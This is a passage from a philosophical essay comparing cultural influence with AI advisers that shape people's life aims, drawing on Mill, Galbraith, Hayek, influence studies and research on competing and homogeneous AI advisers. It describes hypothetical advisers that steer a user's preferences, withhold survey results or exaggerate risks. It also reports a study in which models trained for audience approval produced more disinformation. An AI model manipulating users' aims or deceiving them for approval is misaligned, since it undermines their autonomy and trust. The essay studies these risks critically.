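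For Foucault, power also forms the people it acts on, who learn to watch and correct themselves. This is a problem for Lukes, because if social influence formed the daughters entirely, there may be no answer to what they would have wanted without it. Lukes objects in turn that if structures determined everything, nobody could have acted differently, and it would make no sense to speak of power.

Foucault's description seems the better guide to how impersonal culture is. People in a culture intend many things, including things about one another's lives, but no one designs the whole. Lukes is more useful for deciding whether culture is innocent, because only the people in a culture can be innocent or guilty. The factory owner had no plan for women's lives, but once someone shows him how his wages affect them, he is in the same position as the engineers who discover their adviser's leaning.

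### Textbooks with stated aims

Between 2004 and 2010, China's provinces introduced new high-school textbooks, and the government said openly that it wanted them to shape pupils' beliefs. The chair of the committee that rewrote the politics textbook expected it to "influence an entire generation of young people". In *Curriculum and ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested whether it did.

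Provinces switched to the new books in different years, and in each province only pupils just starting high school got them. Two pupils from the same province who started a year apart could therefore have studied quite different material. In 2013 the researchers surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University. They compared students taught from the old and the new books, allowing for lasting differences between provinces and for nationwide changes from one year's students to the next.

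Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, considered China more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets, as the government had wanted. The differences were around 10 to 20% of a standard deviation. Cantoni and colleagues also calculated a persuasion rate, which is the share of students who held the government's preferred view after using the new books, out of those who would not otherwise have held it. The median rate across all the questions was 8%, and the rate was above 20% for more than a quarter of them. Some of these students had left school almost four years before they were surveyed.

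The government didn't get everything it wanted. It had hoped the books would strengthen a national identity that included ethnic minorities, but they had no significant effect. It had also hoped to make students care more about the environment, but their views moved slightly in the opposite direction, perhaps because they saw environmental protection as a threat to economic growth.

Only 18.6% of the university's undergraduates answered the survey, and they are hardly typical of young people in China. A follow-up with 347 students who had not answered the first time gave broadly similar results, though not on every topic. Students might also have learned which answers were safe to give without changing their minds. But 65% rated their trust in local government at three or lower on a five-point scale, so their answers were not uniformly flattering to the government.

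Two other limits matter more for the comparison with Mara. The survey questions were mostly about opinions, and a student can come to trust the police without reorganising her life. Both groups had also learned politics from state textbooks, so the study measures only the effect of revising those books. The effect of state schooling as a whole could be much larger.

Students who used foreign media held somewhat different political views from those who didn't, but Cantoni and colleagues found no significant difference in how far the new curriculum changed the two groups. The sample may have been too small to reveal one, or the foreign media may have barely covered the textbooks' topics. Even so, the finding should trouble anyone who relies on competing sources, because access to other views did not visibly protect these students. The government had also given them a strong reason to study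 the official view closely by revising the university entrance examination to match the new books, a use of examinations that Mill's rules were meant to prevent.

### A television network and the birth rate

Brazilian women had 6.3 children on average in 1960 and 2.3 in 2000, although the government never adopted a policy to limit births. During much of this time one television network, Rede Globo, was spreading across the country, and its signal reached 4 of the 3,659 census areas in 1970 and 3,147 in 1991. It had a virtual monopoly on producing *novelas*, the soap operas that most Brazilians watched in the evening. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, used the timing of the network's arrival in each area to estimate its effect on births. Bringing up a child is an aim in the sense defined at the start, so this study comes closer to Mara's case than a study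 of political opinions would.

Conversable Economist's blog post *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012) quotes the study's main estimates. Women in areas that received Globo were 0.5 percentage points less likely to give birth in a given year, a difference equal to 5% of the average. An extra 1.6 years of education for women had a comparable effect. Globo's signal could account for about 7% of Brazil's overall decline in fertility.

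The families in the novelas were small. In an analysis of 115 novelas, 72% of the main female characters aged fifty or under had no children, and another 21% had one. In an earlier draft, La Ferrara and colleagues give several reasons to think that the programmes mattered. Births did not fall in an area before the signal arrived, which makes it less likely that Globo merely expanded into areas where families were already shrinking. A rival network that showed imported programmes had no significant effect. Globo's effect was strongest for women close in age to that year's heroines.

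Parents also seem to have borrowed names from the programmes. In areas with the signal, there was a 33% chance that the twenty most popular names for newborns included the name of a main character from that year's novelas, compared with 8.5% elsewhere. This is good evidence that the novelas influenced people, but weaker evidence that they led people to have fewer children.

Probably no one intended the fall in births. The military government that took power in 1964 backed Globo because it wanted to unify the country and control political information. It cared more about populating remote border regions than about family planning, and for a time even advertising contraceptives was illegal. The novelas didn't explicitly discuss family planning. Their fictional families were small partly because a plot about four or five families becomes unmanageable if they all have many children.

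However, several of the writers were in trouble with the regime and saw their scripts as a way to oppose it by spreading new ideas. They criticised machismo and religious tradition, and showed women who worked and pursued their own happiness. Smaller families may have followed from values that the writers promoted on purpose. The case is close to Tilt on births, but has something of Design on women's independence.

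The generals who were the network's most powerful backers hoped to populate the borderlands, but the network they helped to build led women to have fewer children. One dominant source can evidently change what people live for without planning to. But even though most people in the country watched the same programme at eight o'clock, the network caused only a modest share of the decline in births, which gives some support to the view that culture is plural.

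### Many people, one source

Advertising and the example of friends are more familiar influences than either of these. The table shows which version of Mara's story each of the four most resembles.

| Influence | Sources | Intention about people's aims | Closest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese politics textbooks | One, supported by an examination | Stated by the government | Design |
| Brazilian soap operas | One dominant network | Apparently none about family size | Tilt |
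| Rival advertisers | Many | Each wants a sale, and some promote a way of life | Recruitment |
| Friends' example | Many | Usually none | Drift |

Advertisers fit their place only loosely. A cruise line wants Mara to book a cabin and may not care what she does with the rest of her life. But if she sees thousands of advertisements for cruises, kitchens and cars, she may come to think that a good life consists of buying things, which no single advertiser set out to teach her. Each advertisement then belongs to Recruitment and their combined effect to Drift, much as Foucault's local tactics add up to something that nobody designed. (The economists Hayek and John Kenneth Galbraith disagreed about how far advertising determines what people want.)

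Mill thought that people should generally be free to recommend whatever others are free to do, but he was uneasy about persuaders who profit from their advice. He thought that someone who makes a living by encouraging a vice, such as the keeper of a gambling house, can't be impartial, but he could not decide whether that justified punishing the keeper when the gamblers themselves went free. This worry applies to only some of the people who influence Mara. The friend who wants her as a partner in a charity may need her money, but Mara pays nothing for her mother's example, and her mother doesn't profit from it.

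Several friends can pass on the influence of a single source. Suppose that Mara had been a young woman in a small Brazilian town in 1985, with a sister, a neighbour and a colleague who each wanted only one child. She would have had three examples to follow, but all three women might have got the idea from the same novela. To find out how plural her culture was, one would have to count only the people who would have influenced her in the same way even if the TV network had shown large, happy families instead.

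### For whom culture is plural

Hanna grows up in a religious settlement of three hundred people that runs its own school and has no television or internet. Her parents, her aunts and her teachers all expect her to marry within the settlement and raise a large family there. They learned this from the same elders, and if she showed signs of wanting something else, they would all talk to her about it.

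Hanna probably knows more adults well than Mara ever did, but Hanna has only one source of aims. Her culture isn't impersonal either, since she could name the people who want her to have this life. Her case resembles the variant of Recruitment in which everyone has agreed on the marsh beforehand, except that her relatives and teachers also track her.

The settlement makes the country around it more varied. It is one of the many paths that Mill valued, and outsiders might be glad to find it. But variety between communities doesn't give variety to the people inside each one. In a country made up entirely of such settlements, each devoted to something different, every child could still grow up seeing only one way to live.

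Mill's proposals for schools only partly address this. He would let Hanna's parents choose her school, and they would choose the settlement's. He knew that parents can misuse their power, and complained that people guard a father's "absolute and exclusive control" over his children as though the children were literally part of him. But he would make only a minimum of general knowledge compulsory and leave further examinations voluntary, so Hanna could pass without learning why anyone lives differently. Even if she did read that some women become biologists, that would not replace having a biology teacher who loves mud.

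Hanna may be perfectly happy, but Lukes would want to see what her generation does when a bus starts running to the nearest town. If half of them leave, their earlier contentment will look less like agreement. If they visit the town and come home, there will be better reason to think the life suits them, although some may come home only because leaving would mean losing their families.

Few people live as Hanna does, but many have fewer sources than Mara. In Brazil, the network's effect was stronger in poorer and less educated households. La Ferrara and colleagues had expected this, because people in such households were less likely to get information from books and newspapers or to know anyone with a small family. These households may also have had more children to begin with, leaving more room for the number to fall. If the first explanation is right, some people had a more plural culture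 than others in the same town who watched the same channel. People who argue that culture is plural have usually read widely and met many kinds of people, so they may overestimate the variety others encounter.

An adviser could therefore have opposite effects on Mara and Hanna. If it replaced Mara's conversations with her mother, her friends and her old teacher, more of the influence on her would come from a single source. If Hanna used the same adviser and it tried to make her a nurse, it would be deliberately trying to shape her life, but it would also be the first competing source of influence she had ever had.

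The contrast between culture and a designing agent is strongest for someone in Mara's original position, because the people around her disagree, got their aims from different places, and cannot make one another conform. The contrast hardly applies to Hanna, and it applies only in part to a viewer with one channel or a pupil with one textbook. Even Mara's culture is impersonal only in the sense that nobody planned all of it. Her mother and her teacher may both have had plans for her, though she can fairly say in the culture's favour that their plans were different.

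## What competition among influences does for the person influenced

The difference between the plans of Mara's mother and her teacher counts in culture's favour only if it benefits Mara. Economists have argued over a similar question about advertising. Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, claims that as a society grows richer, producers increasingly create the wants they satisfy. They do some of this deliberately through advertising, but some of it happens without anyone trying, as when one family's new car makes the neighbours want one.

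Galbraith imagines demons that attack a man every morning and make him long for silk shirts one day and orange squash the next. Finding him a shirt would be a kindness. But if the person who supplied the shirts had also raised the demons, and every shirt stirred them up further, the man might be better off with fewer demons. Galbraith accepts that wants with bizarre or frivolous origins can be worth satisfying. He objects to defending production by pointing to wants that production created. The company behind Mara's adviser would be making the same circular argument if its only defence was how much she loves the marsh.

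He also thinks a hungry man doesn't need an advertiser to tell him he wants food. Persuaders succeed only with people who are so far from physical need that they no longer know what they want. Mara has the money from her business and has spent two years undecided, so she fits this description well.

Hayek replied in 1961, in an essay reprinted in *Hayek for the 21st Century* (2025). He agreed that people learn nearly all their wants from others, and thought the innate ones were probably limited to food, shelter and sex. But he argued that nobody would want novels if nobody had written any, and that schoolteachers deliberately give their pupils a taste for poetry. If such wants were unimportant because they aren't innate, he reasoned, all of human culture would be unimportant too.

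Defenders of Mara's adviser give the same answer up to this point, but they leave out something Hayek added. Every producer tries to determine what consumers want, but each one's success depends on what the others do and on many other influences. Their "joint but uncoordinated efforts" are only part of what shapes people's tastes, and each consumer can still choose between the rival offers. Hayek conceded that if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity". The adviser in Design comes close to doing this, so Hayek's argument about novels is not enough on its own to defend it.

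Competition may also protect consumers less than Hayek suggests. Two cruise lines compete over which ship Mara boards, but both gain if she comes to believe that free people travel. Neither line can determine which cruise she wants, but together they may do a lot to make her want one. Econlib, an economics website, describes an earlier theory of Galbraith's in which large unions offset the power of large firms, so that competing centres of power protected consumers. He evidently accepted that opposition can protect people, but rival advertisers don't oppose each other about whether people should buy things.

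Hayek also replied that even if each consumer were under pressure from only one producer, the example of other people would soon offset it. This works only if those other people have been under different pressures, which was not true of Brazilian friends who all watched the same novela.

Robert Nozick praised his genetic supermarket for a similar reason, that it involves "no centralized decision fixing the future human type(s)". He doubted that anyone could work out the best way of life in advance, so he preferred to let many communities try different ones and let people leave those they disliked. But the supermarket gives each child only one set of designers, and she can't leave her genes as she might leave a community. It protects humanity from a single plan, whereas Habermas was worried about the individual child. In the same way, if a thousand companies each ran an adviser that settled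 its own customers' aims, no one would control the population, but every customer would be in Mara's position in Design.

### Cancelling, exposing and choosing

People who value conflict among influences may have any of three benefits in mind. One is *cancellation*, in which influences that push in opposite directions have a smaller combined effect. Another is *exposure*, which happens when rivals have a reason to reveal what the others hid or got wrong. The third is *choice*, because someone who can't follow both influences has to decide between them.

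Cancellation requires nothing of Mara. If one film makes city life look exciting and another makes it look lonely, the two may leave her view of it unchanged, even if she has forgotten both. Exposure requires her to hear both sides and see that they are talking about the same thing, though she needn't suspect that either of them wants to influence her. Choice requires her to notice the conflict itself. If her mother praises the parish at Easter and the teacher praises the mud in October, she may be enthusiastic about each in turn without realising that she doesn't have enough evenings for both.

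The benefits also differ in value. Cancellation makes it harder for any one person's plan to succeed, which anyone who shares Garnett's concern about subjection to other people's wills should welcome. But it doesn't make Mara's eventual aim more her own. If her mother and her teacher pull equally hard, the outcome may depend on which film she happened to see that week. Choice comes closer to what Mill wanted, because it requires her to use her own judgment. But conflict doesn't ensure that she chooses, since she could toss a coin or ask an AI adviser to settle the matter.

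### How far the pushes cancel

Many independent influences of equal strength will mostly cancel out if each is as likely to push one way as the other. Suppose a hundred influences each push Mara one unit towards the marsh or away from it, and a coin toss decides each direction. The pushes will rarely balance exactly, but the typical remainder (its standard deviation) is the square root of 100, or 10 units, which is a tenth of the total push. With 10,000 influences, the remainder would typically be 100 units, or 1% of the total.

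This depends on the coin tosses being independent. If *n* influences have a correlation of ρ with one another, the typical net push is

√(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)ρ)

A correlation of only 0.1, which means that any two influences agree 55 times in 100 instead of 50, raises the typical net push of a hundred influences from 10 units to 33. The hundred then cancel about as well as nine independent influences would. Adding more hardly helps, since 10,000 influences with the same correlation would still leave about 32% of their total push.

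The size of each influence also matters. Suppose one source holds 20 of the 100 units and pushes towards the marsh, while the other 80 influences remain independent. The typical net push of those 80 is about 9 units, too small to offset the 20. The total will favour the marsh about 98 times in 100, although the large source supplies only a fifth of the influence on her.

| Influences on Mara | Typical net push |
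|---|---|
| 100 independent influences of one unit | 10 |
| 100 influences of one unit, correlation 0.1 | 33 |
| 80 independent influences, against one source of 20 | 9 against 20 |
| 80 influences with correlation 0.1, against one source of 20 | 27 against 20 |

In the last row, the smaller influences lean slightly the same way and can often outweigh the large source. A close community can therefore resist a powerful outsider better than a crowd of independent people. But it resists by pushing its members in its own direction, as Hanna's settlement does.

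A large source's 20 units towards the marsh have the same effect whether they come from the adviser in Design or the one in Tilt, because the effect doesn't depend on whether anyone intended it. An adviser that tracks Mara would be harder to offset, since it could push more strongly whenever the other influences turned against the marsh.

Real influences don't add up this neatly. One conversation with a dying friend may affect someone more than a thousand advertisements, and people sometimes react against pressure. Still, the model shows why a common source matters even when its effect on each person is slight.

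### Two advisers and a survey

Exposure works differently, because it can leave Mara better informed than if nobody had tried to influence her. Suppose she wants to restore the marsh if plants will grow there, and otherwise would rather run the parish hall. Two advisers have read a survey of the mud that shows whether plants will grow, but Mara knows only that there is a 60% chance they will. The table gives invented scores for how much each of them values each outcome.

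| Outcome | Mara | Adviser who favours the marsh | Adviser who favours the hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| She chooses the marsh and plants grow | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| She chooses the marsh and nothing grows | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| She chooses the hall | 4 | 4 | 7 |

Each adviser shares Mara's preferences but adds three points for its favourite project. If neither tells her anything, she will choose the marsh, because it is worth 4.4 points to her on average and the hall is worth 4. If she knew the survey result, she could average 5.2.

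The adviser that favours the marsh would rather keep Mara ignorant, since it averages 7.4 points if she always chooses the marsh and 7 if she knows the survey's result. The adviser that favours the hall gains by telling her, because its average rises from 4.4 to 6.4, and it could gain even more by exaggerating. If it called the mud hopeless every time that was true and half the time when it wasn't, Mara would still have reason to heed the warning, and she would choose the hall more often than she should. Then the other adviser would gain by showing her the survey. Neither adviser wants her to be fully informed, but each has a reason to correct the other, and the only stable outcomes are those in which she does as well as if she had read the survey herself.

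Now suppose that both advisers favour the marsh. Each averages 7.4 points if both stay silent and 7 if either tells Mara, so neither has a reason to speak. She hears nothing against the marsh from either adviser, and four times in ten she takes on a marsh where nothing will grow.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove a general version of the first result. In their model, a user, Alice, has to choose an action without knowing the state of the world. She can talk to several AI advisers, who know things she doesn't and have their own preferences about which action she takes. Each adviser commits in advance to a way of conducting conversations, much as a company does when it releases a model. Alice sees these commitments, talks to the advisers and then acts. The commitments form an equilibrium if no adviser could get a result it prefers by changing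 its own commitment while the others kept theirs.

The main condition is that for every action and every state of the world,

|*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε

Here *u* is how much Alice values the result, and *U*₁ to *U*ₖ are how much the advisers value it. The weights *w* are zero or more and add up to 1, and *c* is a constant that doesn't affect what anyone would choose. The formula means that some weighted average of the advisers' preferences must match Alice's to within ε. Her preferences must therefore lie in or near the convex hull of theirs, which is the set of all such averages.

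In the survey example, the equally weighted average of the two opposed advisers' preferences matches Mara's exactly, apart from a constant 1.5 points added to everything, so ε is zero. When both advisers favour the marsh, every weighted average favours it too, and no constant can bring ε below 1.5. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose AI advisers come from drug companies. Each adviser's preferences favour patients' recovery but also sales of its own company's drugs. Because one company's sales come at another's expense, these biases cancel out if all the relevant companies take part, and the simple average of the advisers' preferences matches the doctor's.

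The proof starts from the fact that, in an equilibrium, any adviser could switch to helping Alice as well as possible, but none would gain by it. The switch therefore wouldn't raise a weighted average of the advisers' preferences either. Since that average matches Alice's own preferences, she already does as well as she would after the switch. If the match is off by ε, the error can enter once for the equilibrium and once for the alternative, so she may lose up to 2ε.

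This reasoning supports three results.

- Alice talks to all the advisers. If an adviser with exactly her preferences could teach her which action is best, she does as well in every equilibrium as she would with that adviser, less at most 2ε.
- Alice is less than perfectly rational. She honestly reports her estimates as she talks, and picks the options that look better more often without always picking the best. She still does nearly as well as possible, provided that her information and the advisers' overlap enough for each to make the other less useful. Her remaining mistakes and the randomness in her choices add to the loss.
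- Alice tries out all the advisers and then uses only the best one. The 2ε guarantee holds without any assumption about how much an ideal adviser could teach her. It relies on the rejected advisers still caring about what she does, since each would rather win her over with good information than leave her to a rival.

Hearing both sides isn't enough if they don't respond to each other. Collina and colleagues describe a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability two thirds, and the judge gets 2 points for a correct verdict and 1 for a mistake. The prosecutor always prefers a conviction and the defence lawyer an acquittal, but their preferences add up to the judge's. If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer reveals just enough to get all innocent defendants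 and half of the guilty ones acquitted, and the judge averages 5/3 points. If the lawyers respond to each other, the judge gets the full 2.

This limits how much the theorem helps a defender of culture. In Drift, Mara's mother and teacher have never discussed tidal mud, and neither adjusts to what the other does. Their influences may partly cancel, but neither exposes what the other left out. The theorem fits much better with a version of Recruitment in which the teacher hears what Mara's mother has been saying about the marsh and comes round to answer it.

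### Tests of the condition

Collina and colleagues also tested whether mixing several imperfect advisers can reproduce a user's preferences. In one test, a language model stood in for the user and judged 1,000 ethical scenarios as an ordinary person would. The advisers were 100 versions of the same model with differently worded instructions. The average squared difference from the user's judgments was about 52% lower for the best weighted combination of the advisers' judgments than for the best single adviser. For films, with real viewers' average ratings in place of the user's judgments, it was about 75% lower.

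They then tried to reproduce individual people's answers to American polls on subjects such as gender, race and climate by combining the answers of nine language models. Again, the best combination was consistently closer to a person's answers than any single model was, and adding models generally improved the match.

These tests show that a good combination often exists, but not that companies compete as the theorem assumes or that users can find the right combination. A simple average did poorly, and for films it was worse than the best single adviser. The theorem doesn't require Alice to calculate the weights, but someone who asks five chatbots the same question and averages their answers can't count on its benefits. No weighting can remove a bias that all the advisers share, so having more companies helps less if their systems give similar answers.

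In simulations of small markets with up to six advisers, Alice did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and often better. Adding a second adviser helped her considerably in most cases.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, show that a similar guarantee can hold for every user at once, even when users have different preferences, if companies tailor their advisers to each user. If each company must offer everyone the same adviser, the guarantee can fail, and there are equilibria in which nobody learns anything useful. A company may hold back information because some users would act on it in ways the company dislikes, even though all users would be better off with it.

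In a competitive market, the knowledge of Mara that helps one adviser track her would also help its rivals tell her what she in particular needs to know. This is a problem for anyone who distrusts personal advisers and prefers films and books, which are the same for everyone.

### Rivals who compete for approval

In the theorem, an adviser wins Alice over by being useful to her, because she can judge how useful each adviser is. Real persuaders may find it easier to win by sounding good. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another language model, playing twenty audience members, chose between pairs of messages, and El and Zou trained the first two models on the winning messages. They compared how often the models produced five kinds of harmful content before and after training.

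The trained models won over the simulated audience more often, but they also produced more harmful content in 18 of the 20 comparisons. In the worst case, the share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, though for the other model it fell from 7.8% to as low as 5.5%. The harmful content appeared even though the models were told to stay truthful. Real people comparing sales pitches from one of the models preferred the trained version's pitch in 56% of 925 cases, so what persuaded the simulated audience seems to persuade people too.

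The writers competed, but neither could expose a product feature that the other had invented, and the audience had only the two messages to go on. The result is therefore consistent with the theorem, and shows what to expect when people reward persuaders for messages they can't check. Answers to questions about how to live are often hard to check too. Mara may need years to find out whether the marsh was a good choice, and she will never find out how she would have liked the parish hall.

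Rival advisers may also confuse the person they advise. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that they assume Alice draws the right conclusions from what she hears and makes the best possible use of her advisers. A less capable user might know less after hearing two clever advisers than she did before. An adviser that can't hide the survey from Mara could tell her that such surveys are often wrong, and its rival could say the same about cost estimates for the parish hall. She might then stop considering evidence and follow whichever adviser spoke last.

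Some confusion is appropriate, however. If the marsh and the hall would suit her about equally well, an adviser that left her certain that one was better would have misled her. Her two undecided years in Drift may have been unpleasant, but they could also have been an accurate response to having several good lives to choose from. Confusion does more harm when a persuader creates it to stop her from learning something that would settle the question.

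### Preferences that the advisers help to form

A more serious limitation of the theorem here is that Collina and colleagues fix Alice's preferences from the start, and conversation with the advisers changes only what she believes about the world. Likewise, in the survey example, Mara already knew how much she would value a living marsh, a dead one and the parish hall. But her actual question was what to value, and in Design the adviser settled that for her.

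If advisers can change preferences, an adviser can meet the theorem's condition too easily, by making a person's preferences match its own. Suppose Mara's adviser has gradually brought her to care about the marsh exactly as much as it wants her to. Giving that adviser all the weight now makes ε zero. By this measure her adviser is perfectly aligned and she needs no competition, but this is because the adviser designed her preferences. As in Galbraith's circle, the adviser produces the preferences by which we would judge it.

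Judging an outcome by the person's earlier preferences works when those preferences were settled, as with a devoted parishioner whom an adviser talks out of her faith. Mara's earlier preferences didn't rank either the marsh or the hall above the other, so they can't show that the adviser led her to the wrong one.

She may still have had firm preferences about how to decide. Perhaps she wanted to hear the drawbacks of anything she was about to take up, and to talk to somebody who had done it for ten years. Competing advisers could serve those preferences much as the theorem describes, because the one who favours the hall has good reason to tell her about January on the mud. They could also correct her factual mistakes, and she may give up an aim on learning that nothing will grow. Cancellation doesn't depend on fixed preferences, since the pushes act directly on what she comes to want, but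 all it does for her is weaken the push.

The timing of the competing source also matters. If Mara consults a second adviser in the first week, while she is still undecided, it can interest her in something else or show her what the first one left out. If she waits six months, she will already love the marsh, and an adviser that served her preferences perfectly would help her order the seedlings.

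## What is lost when most people consult one adviser

Mara's adviser led her to a salt marsh project, and her town gains a salt marsh. If the adviser leads a million other people to similar projects, it also changes which lives everyone else can observe and learn from. The population may lose something even if each of those people is as happy with the result as Mara is. To find out whether it does, we need an account of how one source's views spread among people who also listen to one another.

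### How views spread through a crowd

The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple model in 1974. Everyone starts with a view that one can write as a number, such as how many hours a week it takes to restore a marsh. In every round, each person replaces her view with a weighted average of the views she hears, including her own:

new *x*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ₁*x*₁ + *w*ᵢ₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ᵢₙ*x*ₙ

Each person's weights are zero or more, add up to 1 and stay the same from round to round. If everyone hears from everyone else, directly or through other people, and gives some weight to her own view, they all end up with the same number, which is a weighted average of their starting views. How much someone counts in that average depends on how much weight others give her and on how much those others count.

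In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2010), the economists Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson studied when a large crowd settles on the right number. They assumed that each person's first estimate is the truth plus an error, and that the errors are independent and average out to zero. The crowd's final view is a weighted average of these estimates. They proved that it approaches the truth as the crowd grows if, and only if, the most influential member's share of that average shrinks towards zero. As with the influences on Mara, independent errors mostly cancel, but the error of someone who keeps a fixed share of the average remains however large the crowd becomes.

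Suppose people's first guesses about the marsh are typically wrong by 10 hours. If 1,000 people have equal influence, their final view will typically be wrong by about 0.3 hours. If one of them has a fifth of the influence, their final view will typically be wrong by about 2 hours, even in a crowd of a million.

A source that never changes its view is the extreme case. If everyone gives it 5% of the weight and divides the other 95% among people, who on the whole receive as much attention as they give, each round closes 5% of the average gap between the people and the source. Half of the gap remains after about 14 rounds, and about 8% (0.95⁵⁰) remains after 50. Everyone's views eventually converge on the source's, even though it gets only 5% of the weight in each round.

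Ignoring the source doesn't help much, because a person would still hear its view from her friends. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) similarly point out in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* that the chatbots other people treat as friends will influence us too, through the people we know.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In the table, people's average view starts at 0 and the source's view at 10.

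| What people listen to, apart from one another | Average view after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| One source that stays at 10, with 5% of the weight | 9.2 |
| Two sources that stay at 10 and −10, with 5% each | 0 |
| One source with 5% of the weight, which moves 5% of the way towards people's average each round | 5.0 |
| One source that stays at 10, with 5% of the weight, while everyone keeps 20% on her own original view | 2.0 |

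An equal and opposite second source leaves people midway between the two. This keeps the crowd from adopting the first source's view, but it doesn't preserve anyone's original view. Someone who started at 8 also ends up near 0, and she gets there sooner than she would have reached a single source's view, because the two sources together take 10% of her attention. The last row uses an assumption introduced by the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen: people never entirely let go of what they first thought, which limits the effect of a constant source.

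The model shows whose views decide where people end up. It can't show that a dominant source makes them alike, because in DeGroot's version they become alike even without one. The model also suits questions with a right answer, such as how many hours it takes to restore a marsh, better than questions that may have no single right answer, such as whether to restore one. If half the people in a crowd were better suited to working on parish halls, agreeing to restore marshes would not make the crowd wiser. But people choose their aims partly on facts, such as how lonely the work is and how many people regret it after ten years, and a crowd can get these facts badly wrong if everyone relies on the same source.

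### Learning that nobody directs

In the table, people lose the least influence over their own views when the source learns from them or when they hold on to what they already thought. Koralus doubts that centrally controlled AI guidance would leave enough room for either. His argument starts from science and markets, where many people try different things and respond to what happens. He thinks this process of adapting is worth more than anything it has produced so far, because the world keeps changing.

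A system that steers people towards good choices has to rely on a model of what each choice leads to. The more decisions people make through that system, the less often they think about options that its model has ruled out. Fewer people then try those options, so fewer discover that the model was wrong about them or is out of date. Personalising the advice doesn't solve this if every version relies on the same model.

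Koralus illustrates the danger with pensions. For much of the twentieth century, many employees in Europe and the United States could expect a pension based on their final salary. They had little to decide, so it made sense not to think about it. When pensions changed, not thinking about them became costly. Employers can now protect people by enrolling them automatically, but this may leave them no better prepared for the next change. Automatic plans also tend to buy index funds, which hold all the shares in some market index. Some economists worry that financial markets could become less stable if too much money moves into such funds. Koralus uses this possibility, without predicting it, to show that a default can change the conditions that made it a good one.

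Koralus also argues that people discover some of their values by making decisions. If an AI system helps with most of someone's decisions, it may influence the criteria she uses to judge them, including the decision to keep using it. Widespread reliance on the same criteria also gives outsiders a reason to exploit them. Agencies already charge companies for help appearing in ChatGPT's answers. Koralus notes that separate systems trained on the same data can share this weakness.

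A defender of central advice could answer that an adviser with a million users might learn faster than a culture does. In Drift, someone who ruins a marsh may never meet the person about to make the same mistake in the next county, but an adviser could hear from the first and warn the second. This is a real advantage, and Koralus claims only that central systems aren't guaranteed to adapt. However, the adviser can learn only about lives that people try. If it sends everyone to the marshes, it will learn a lot about marshes but know less each year about parish halls.

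The adviser could deal with this by recommending the parish hall to some people to see how they get on. But then it would be choosing Mara's aim so that others might learn from it. A varied culture produces the same information without using anyone in this way, because people try different lives for their own reasons.

### How alike the advisers are

Most countries have several AI systems to choose from, but these are closer to a single adviser if they give the same advice. *When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cody Collier put everyday questions to 65 models from 30 companies and recorded 127,918 answers. When Collier asked which book would change the user's life, 73% of the answers named *Man's Search for Meaning*, by the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl. Computer science made up 90% of the answers to the question of what to study, and index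 funds made up 98% of the answers that named anything when the question was where to put $10,000.

Telling the models to avoid the obvious answer mostly led them all to the same second answer. An independent recount of Collier's data produced slightly different figures but the same pattern. Collier used the models without any memory of the user and without the standing instructions that companies add to their products, so real conversations may vary more. The answers did change when the question included details that nobody else would supply, or a random number to use in choosing an answer.

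Some of this agreement is harmless. Emily Wenger, who studies the similarity of language models at Duke University, told AlgorithmWatch that we expect them to agree about facts and proper language use. An index fund may be sensible for most people with $10,000, and one person buying it doesn't usually make it worse for others. But a degree loses value if too many people get the same one, and a new product's name is of little use if everyone else has chosen it too.

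Schipper's *Why AI gives everyone the same name* (2026) found that this had already happened to names. Schipper asked 19 models to name ten imaginary projects, and nine of them converged on names like Ledgerly. The number of projects called Ledgerly on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, rose from 10 to 803. When Schipper named his own word game Glyphfall in February 2026, GitHub had no project with that name. By November it had fifteen, and the developers of two others told him that an AI had suggested the name. Names matter far less than aims, but they are easy to count, and they show that similar suggestions can lead people who have never met to make the same choice.

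A more systematic comparison gives a less gloomy picture of how AI systems are changing. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 models about 155 topics, such as democracy, nuclear weapons and K-pop, using 200 different wordings for each. They split 1.7 million answers into 70 million separate claims, grouped the claims that meant the same thing, and measured variety with a formula that ecologists use for counting species:

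*D* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group *i*. If an adviser recommended four projects equally often, *D* would be 4. If it recommended the marsh 85% of the time and each of the other three 5% of the time, *D* would be 1.8, although a user who asked enough times could still get all four suggestions.

By this measure, models have become more varied in recent years in every family tested except Qwen. GPT-5 and Gemma 3 showed the largest gains from one generation to the next. But every model was still less varied than the top 40 pages of a Google search. GPT-5, the most varied model, averaged 2,621, and the search averaged 3,110. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied than Google, but by these figures it was about 16% less varied; 18.7% is how much more varied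 the search was than GPT-5. The true gap is probably larger, because Wright and colleagues had too few claims from the search to measure all of its variety.

Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more. Models that could draw on web pages gave considerably more varied answers, but Wright and colleagues expect this advantage to last only as long as people write most of those pages. On topics specific to one country, the English answers usually matched English Wikipedia better than local-language Wikipedia.

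This comparison is about information rather than advice, and about what a whole population could learn, since few people read 40 pages about anything. Someone who reads the first search result may see less variety than someone who asks a chatbot several questions, but a thousand people who follow different links will together know more than a thousand who ask GPT-5.

### Which values the advice favours

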